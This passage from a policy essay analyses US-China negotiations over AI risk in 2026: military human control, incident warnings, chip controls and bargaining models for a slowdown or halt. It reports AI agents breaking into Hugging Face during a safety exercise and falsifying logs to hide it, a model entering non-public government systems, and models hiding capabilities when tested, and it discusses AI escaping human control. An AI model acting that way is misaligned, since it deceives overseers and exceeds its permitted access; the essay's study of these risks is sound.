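2. AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
3. A human must take part in launching any "major military operation".

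The three versions would have different effects. If a general approves an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets, he has complied with the third version, because a human was involved in launching the operation. He has broken the first, because the drones' later decisions were also military decisions. Whether he has broken the second depends on whether each strike is a major action. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the same difficulty and notes that Washington has not explained how much human involvement would be enough.

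China has not confirmed any of the three. According to Centrum.cz's summary, its foreign ministry's account of the meeting was that both countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, with no mention of military systems. VOA reports that no written statement issued after the talks includes the agreement Bessent described. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

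Bessent may have accurately reported something that Xi said privately and didn't want to publish, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a specific promise, which would be easy because the two ideas overlap. The public record doesn't settle which. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered much less, but each president could hold the other to it because both governments had written it down.

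Both armed forces have reasons to prefer loose wording on human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Neither plan rules out human control, but requiring a general to approve every step would sacrifice some of the speed both militaries want.

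Bessent insisted that the agreement has "nothing to do with competition". This follows the advice of principled negotiation to treat a shared fear of accidents separately from a contest over who is stronger. The two will be hard to keep apart if one side comes to believe that human approval slows its forces more than the other's.

### Between Shenzhen and Miami

The next session of the AI dialogue was due before the end of November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave the date as 27 November and claimed both governments had confirmed it. By early December, neither government appears to have published an account of the session or announced a postponement. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may be counting the discussions there as the session. If the two sides did meet on the 27th, they have not announced a definition of an incident, staff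 for the channel or an exchange of testing methods.

Trade friction grew in the same weeks. On 24 November China suspended for two more months its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and other minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) explains that many observers saw the original December 2024 ban as retaliation for American chip restrictions. China could therefore use the ban as leverage in the chip dispute, but for now it has chosen not to. The next day Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

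On 30 November three American departments and agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, hours after Beijing imposed export controls on some advanced robots and their parts. China's commerce ministry replied the next day. It accused Washington of restricting remote access to overseas computing power and advanced semiconductors to suppress China's AI development, and urged it to stop imposing unilateral restrictions, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. The ministry made the complaint in a general trade statement and did not threaten to leave the AI dialogue.

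Xi plans to attend the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where he and Trump would meet for the fourth time in 2026. The two governments still have to settle the tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide whether to extend the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Beijing has placed the AI dialogue within the trade consultations, so if the truce ends, it is unclear whether He and Bessent could keep talking about AI incidents while their governments raise tariffs on each other.

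## Which AI risks the two governments can bargain over

Even if their talks broke down, both governments would still face some of the same dangers from AI. One way to sort the issues is to suppose that China got everything it wanted on each, and to see whether Americans would be better or worse off. If China had perfect control of its nuclear missiles, Americans would be safer. If it had all the AI chips it wanted, Washington would consider itself worse off. The other issues lie in between:

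| Issue | Interest that both governments have | Where their interests clash |
|---|---|---|
| Machine error in nuclear command | No accidental launch | Hardly at all on who decides to launch, but sharply on how many warheads each may have |
| AI agents that escape control | No attacks on their own networks | A warning embarrasses the country where the incident began |
| AI that helps small groups make weapons | No terrorist attacks with germs or chemicals | Limits on freely downloadable models would weigh more on Chinese companies, which publish many of the best ones |
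| Ways of testing advanced AI | Better tests | Test results can reveal how capable a country's models are |
| Advanced chips | Some trade in older chips | China wants the best ones, and the US wants to withhold them |
| Leadership in AI | None | Only one country can be ahead |

### Harms that neither government wants

Neither government gains if a computer launches a nuclear missile by mistake, which is why Biden and Xi could agree in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. China may be more tempted to automate than the United States because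 it has far fewer warheads.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also gives Beijing's usual objection to three-way arms talks, that they would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller. The three governments can therefore discuss accidents without first agreeing on the size of their arsenals.

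The danger from small groups with weapons comes partly from AI models that anyone can download. The *Singapore Consensus*, a set of priorities for AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI already outperforms PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and that users can consistently get round the safeguards. It also reports that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Nobody can recall a model after its developer publishes it, so a dangerous one released in either country would soon be available in both.

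One proposal is to screen orders for synthetic DNA around the world. This is an attractive subject for negotiators because neither country would have to slow its AI companies or reveal how good its models are. Limits on open-weight models would be harder to agree on. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, both powers would benefit from keeping dangerous technology away from others, but here China would give up more than the United States.

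AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, have already broken into systems their developers never meant them to enter. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Both cases involved an American company and neither is known to have done much damage, but an agent that ignores its instructions could also break into Chinese systems.

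### When to send a warning

The September agreement to warn each other of AI incidents was meant for such cases. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the channel to a nuclear hotline. The comparison is a little generous, because a president knows when he has launched a missile but may not know that a company has lost control of an agent. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

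Triolo suggested one trigger, an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. The two suggestions give different results:

| Incident | Triolo's trigger | Chan's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face, an American platform | Warn | Probably don't warn |
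| An American model enters an Australian government service | Don't warn, because the system is in neither country | Don't warn |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | Warn | Warn |

Chan's trigger would lead to fewer warnings and fewer embarrassments. But by the time a warning came, the damage might already have happened, and the victim might already have decided that it was an attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and responding, so one could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

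A hypothetical case shows how much a warning could help. Suppose Chinese engineers find an AI agent from American servers inside a power company's network, and at first think an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would send a warning after 80% of accidents and would falsely claim an accident in 30% of attacks. A warning would then raise the Chinese estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to 73%. Silence would lower it to 22%, so once the channel exists, failing to use it would make an attack seem more likely.

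If American companies told their own government about only half of their accidents, Washington could warn Beijing of only 40% of them. A warning would raise the estimate to just 57%, and silence would lower it to 46%, so the channel would hardly matter. This strongly supports Triolo's point about domestic reporting.

A warning is most convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because an attacker who sent one would give up surprise. That favours a low threshold for sending warnings, at least between technical staff. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, said that incidents affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the two leaders. The governments could combine these ideas by setting a low threshold for contact between technical staff and a high one for alerting the leaders.

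The two governments already have channels for discussing the military side. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November. The two militaries have made slow progress on their memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

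Beijing and Washington can run an incident channel without trusting each other's long-term aims, as long as each wants to avoid retaliating by mistake. Bessent has similarly described the AI dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

### Sharing ways to test AI

Bengio and colleagues believe that rivals can share much of their safety research, except for sensitive intellectual property, because it benefits everyone "at little to no competitive cost". Their 2026 report came out of a conference in Singapore in May and drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei and Alibaba.

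*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials support talks on AI safety because the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument is public and should worry Beijing, but Chinese officials have the same opportunity to learn about American weaknesses.

How much a government reveals depends on what it shares. Sharing a better way to isolate an agent during a test reveals almost nothing about the agent's capabilities. Questions that test whether a model can help design a pathogen are more sensitive, because they show which steps the testers consider difficult. Test results for an unreleased model are the most sensitive, because they show how far ahead a company is.

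One of the Singapore report's priorities is tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested and may hide its capabilities. Both countries have this problem, and a method of catching such a model doesn't make models more capable, so an American company could probably explain the method to a Chinese laboratory without losing much of its lead.

Even so, "little to no competitive cost" is too optimistic for some of the work. Bengio and colleagues also write that worries about reliability and security are holding back companies' use of AI agents, so progress on safety helps innovation. A country that shares a way to make agents more reliable may help its rival sell more of them.

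In a 2025 paper, Ben Bucknall of Oxford University and his co-authors considered which areas of technical safety research geopolitical rivals could share. They concluded that research on verification and on shared protocols might be suitable. Verification means checking that the other side is keeping a promise, such as not to secretly train a larger model. Joint work on verification would help both sides equally, and the two governments would need the results before they could sign anything more ambitious. Chan would start by sharing only technical information that isn't sensitive, and he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

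### Chips and how far ahead is enough

The dispute over chips is close to zero-sum. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero as saying that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". There is some room for a deal on older chips. Trump has left open the possibility of selling them, and he acknowledged that China will make its own if America refuses to supply any.

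Leadership in AI looks even harder to share, but asking about interests can still help, because wanting to be ahead can mean several things. If a fixed lead would be enough for Washington, it could give up anything beyond that without feeling less safe. If it always wants a larger lead, it would count any Chinese gain as a loss.

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, gave a limited version of the aim on 1 December. He denied that the United States was "pursuing the strangulation of China" but said that it insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. He did not say how favourable the balance had to be.

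In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, reports that several people in Washington told her the United States needed a larger lead over China before it could slow down its own AI development. None had a clear answer when she asked how large a lead would be enough. Judging from American policy, she concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". She thinks anxiety about China explains this better than measurements do, since evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. A few conversations don't establish what the government wants, but if she is right, American negotiators would have trouble working out their own reservation point.

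### What a joint slowdown would cost the leader

Suppose the United States leads China in AI, and both agree to slow the development of their most advanced models. Each avoids a harm worth R points. The slowdown also lets China catch up, which shifts an advantage worth d points from the United States to China. Overall, the United States gains R − d and China gains R + d.

In Grieco's formula, a state subtracts k times the gap between its rival's gain and its own. For the leader:

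1. The gap is (R + d) − (R − d) = 2d.
2. The deal is worth (R − d) − 2kd.
3. This is positive only if R > d(1 + 2k).

With d = 3, the leader's decision depends heavily on R:

| Harm that each side avoids (R) | The leader accepts if k is below |
|---|---|
| 3 or less | No value of k is low enough |
| 4 | 0.17 (1/6) |
| 10 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 2.8 |

When R is 4, even a mild concern about China's gain makes Washington refuse, but when R is 20, Washington could care nearly three times as much about the gap as about its own gain and still sign.

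R is an estimate of the harm a slowdown would prevent, and a modest shift in opinion can change it a lot. If each country would lose 1,000 points in a disaster, R is 4 when the slowdown lowers the chance of disaster by 0.4 percentage points, and 20 when it lowers the chance by 2 percentage points. Someone can therefore think a disaster is quite likely and still oppose a slowdown because she believes it would only delay the disaster.

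If the two governments discussed their interests honestly, each would learn how large the other thinks R is, but not how large R actually is. They might not learn even that, because in the formula the follower gains d from the deal and so accepts it at any k, even if R is zero. American officials would therefore have reason to discount Chinese warnings about dangerous AI. Evidence that both sides can check themselves would carry more weight, such as a test that both countries' scientists can repeat or an accident that harms both countries.

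China has rejected calls to slow down, which the formula doesn't predict. One likely reason is that nobody offered it the deal above. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote the essay on pacing AI that prompted much of the debate in September. In it, he wanted democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" while they slowed down. Qian quotes him as warning that if they slowed by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

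A slowdown that froze both countries in place would keep either from gaining on the other, but it would be fair only if both expected the present gap to last. Suppose Americans think their lead would grow by 3 points without a deal, while the Chinese think it would shrink by 3. Each side believes a freeze would take 3 points from it and give them to the other, so both now need R > 3(1 + 2k). The singer and the concert hall owner could turn their different forecasts into a deal because each could bet on his own forecast, whereas a freeze would make each government give up the gain it expects.

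Negotiators can also try to reduce d. If China accepted American chip controls for as long as a joint slowdown lasted, it would catch up more slowly. If this cut d from 3 to 1, the leader would accept R = 4 whenever k was below 1.5, rather than only when k was below 1/6.

### The claim that whoever wins AI wins

Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as part of an American belief that a race with China is already under way. If he is right, d is enormous and no leader should slow down. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the dominance doctrine and set out the reasoning behind it:

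- AI will take over AI research, so a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up.
- The leader will use its AI to build weapons that can neutralise any opponent's defences, possibly including nuclear ones.
- The leader will keep control of its AI.

They contrast it with the extinction doctrine, whose supporters agree that superintelligence could come soon and would be immensely powerful but expect it to escape human control and defeat everyone.

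Both views have prominent American supporters. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November warning that humans would struggle to control an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a ban on superintelligence.

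The fear of losing control of AI is easy to find in China. Xi raised the subject with Trump in Shenzhen, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, sits on the Singapore report's steering committee. The closest Chinese parallel to Trump's slogan comes from the head of Alibaba, who has made human-level AI his company's main objective but did not claim that the first country to build it would dominate the rest. Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They may be right, but a government that believed in a decisive race and was behind would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

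Some scholars dispute the first two steps of the dominance argument. Fearon argues that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Others think spies would soon give the loser what the winner had.

The third step matters most for bargaining. Suppose that winning the race and controlling the result is worth 100 points, that losing to the rival costs 100, that losing control of AI costs both countries 100, and that joint restraint is worth 0. Give the leader a 70% chance of winning if both countries race:

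| Chance that the winner keeps control | Leader's result if both race | Leader's result if only it races |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −44 | −20 |
| 60% | −16 | +20 |
| 90% | +26 | +80 |

At 60%, for example, the leader has a 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% chance of winning and keeping control, so racing is worth 42 − 58 = −16 on average.

If the winner has only a 40% chance of keeping control, the leader is better off with joint restraint even when it could cheat and win, so the main obstacle is getting each side to trust that the other sees this. At 60%, the leader prefers joint restraint to a race but does best by cheating, so a deal would need strong inspections. At 90%, it prefers a race to joint restraint. If the leader expects its rival to race whatever happens, it should race in all three cases, since it would lose 100 by holding back alone.

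The table treats defeat by a rival as no better than losing control of AI. If losing control were ten times as bad as defeat, then even with a 90% chance that the winner kept control, racing would be worth −64 to the leader if both sides raced and −10 if only the leader did. American and Chinese leaders could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about racing, if one side feared defeat more and the other feared losing control more.

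Some of the growing evidence on whether people can control AI systems is troubling. Bengio and colleagues write that AI behaviour that undermines human control is now "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". This supports doubts about the third step, but it doesn't show that a much more capable system would defeat its makers. So far people have been able to stop the systems that misbehaved.

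### Chips for safety, or a halt

Washington could offer China more chips in return for safety commitments, such as testing models before release and letting foreigners check the results. As with a slowdown, both countries avoid some harm, the follower gains computing power, and the leader signs only if the harm avoided is large enough.

If a commitment protects China as well as America, China should be willing to make it without getting anything in return. Once Washington offers chips for it, Beijing has a reason to hold it back, like the husband in Lax and Sebenius's custody example. Offering chips makes more sense for commitments that China would not otherwise make, such as limits on the open-weight models that help its companies compete.

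Washington also can't take back chips after it sells them, while Beijing could drop a commitment at any time. Renting out computing power would suit this kind of deal much better than selling chips, because Washington could cut off access within hours. But in November, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on rented computing power.

The most ambitious proposal is a treaty to stop superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. They propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt:

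- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times that many.
- Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a monitored facility.
- Governments ban research that would advance AI towards superintelligence.

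Scher and colleagues include the ban on research because developers can also improve AI through better methods, without using more chips. The 1922 caps on battleships left a similar gap because they didn't limit the number of cruisers. Inspectors can find a building full of chips much more easily than they can detect research, so Scher and colleagues would also rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

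They admit that the agreement would give up America's lead, could leak sensitive information through inspections, and lacks the political support it needs, but they still prefer it to a race. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

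To sign, both governments would have to believe that uncontrolled AI threatens them more than they threaten each other. The proposals require very different degrees of agreement:

| Proposal | What both governments have to believe | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | A mistaken retaliation would hurt both | Companies that hide accidents, and no agreed threshold |
| Joint work on testing and verification | Better tests help both more than they help the rival | Fear of revealing capabilities |
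| Chips for safety commitments | The commitments are worth more than the computing power | Washington's wish to keep its lead, and commitments that Beijing can drop |
| Treaty to halt superintelligence | Losing control is worse than losing the race | Nearly everything about the present rivalry |

### How much further the talks can go

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, so both governments still hope to win. Zhu Feng, dean of a school of international studies in Nanjing, took a similar view of the Shenzhen summit, saying it would not change America's fundamental choice to compete with China.

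The events of 2026 mostly support McGuire. By September both governments knew that hundreds of agents had escaped a test and attacked a well-known company, and they responded with a channel they had yet to define. But his argument depends on how dangerous the two governments now think AI is. A serious accident could change their view quickly, as the 1973 war, which killed thousands of people, changed what Egypt and Israel would accept.

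Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a simple conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit". He would have each government explain how it sees the dangers of advanced AI and what it can do about them at home. This requires much less of the two governments than a treaty, and it might slowly bring their estimates of R closer together.

Scientists outside government can help the two governments bargain over AI risks. Amadori and colleagues note that Western and Chinese experts meeting in Beijing in 2024 proposed red lines for AI, including that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Neither government had to accept or reject the idea, because neither had proposed it. Such a group could also draft a threshold for incident warnings and revise it as each side objected, much as the Americans revised their drafts at Camp David.

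Unofficial groups are not always independent of official positions. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) came from a programme led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. Its contributors warn that no country can escape AI's risks. They also call for a UN-centred system and blame export controls on a "zero-sum game mindset", in line with two of Beijing's main demands. An American official who agreed with the warning could not easily endorse the rest. Bengio and colleagues kept to research priorities and said theirs was not a policy document, which probably made it easier for people from both Huawei and OpenAI to contribute.
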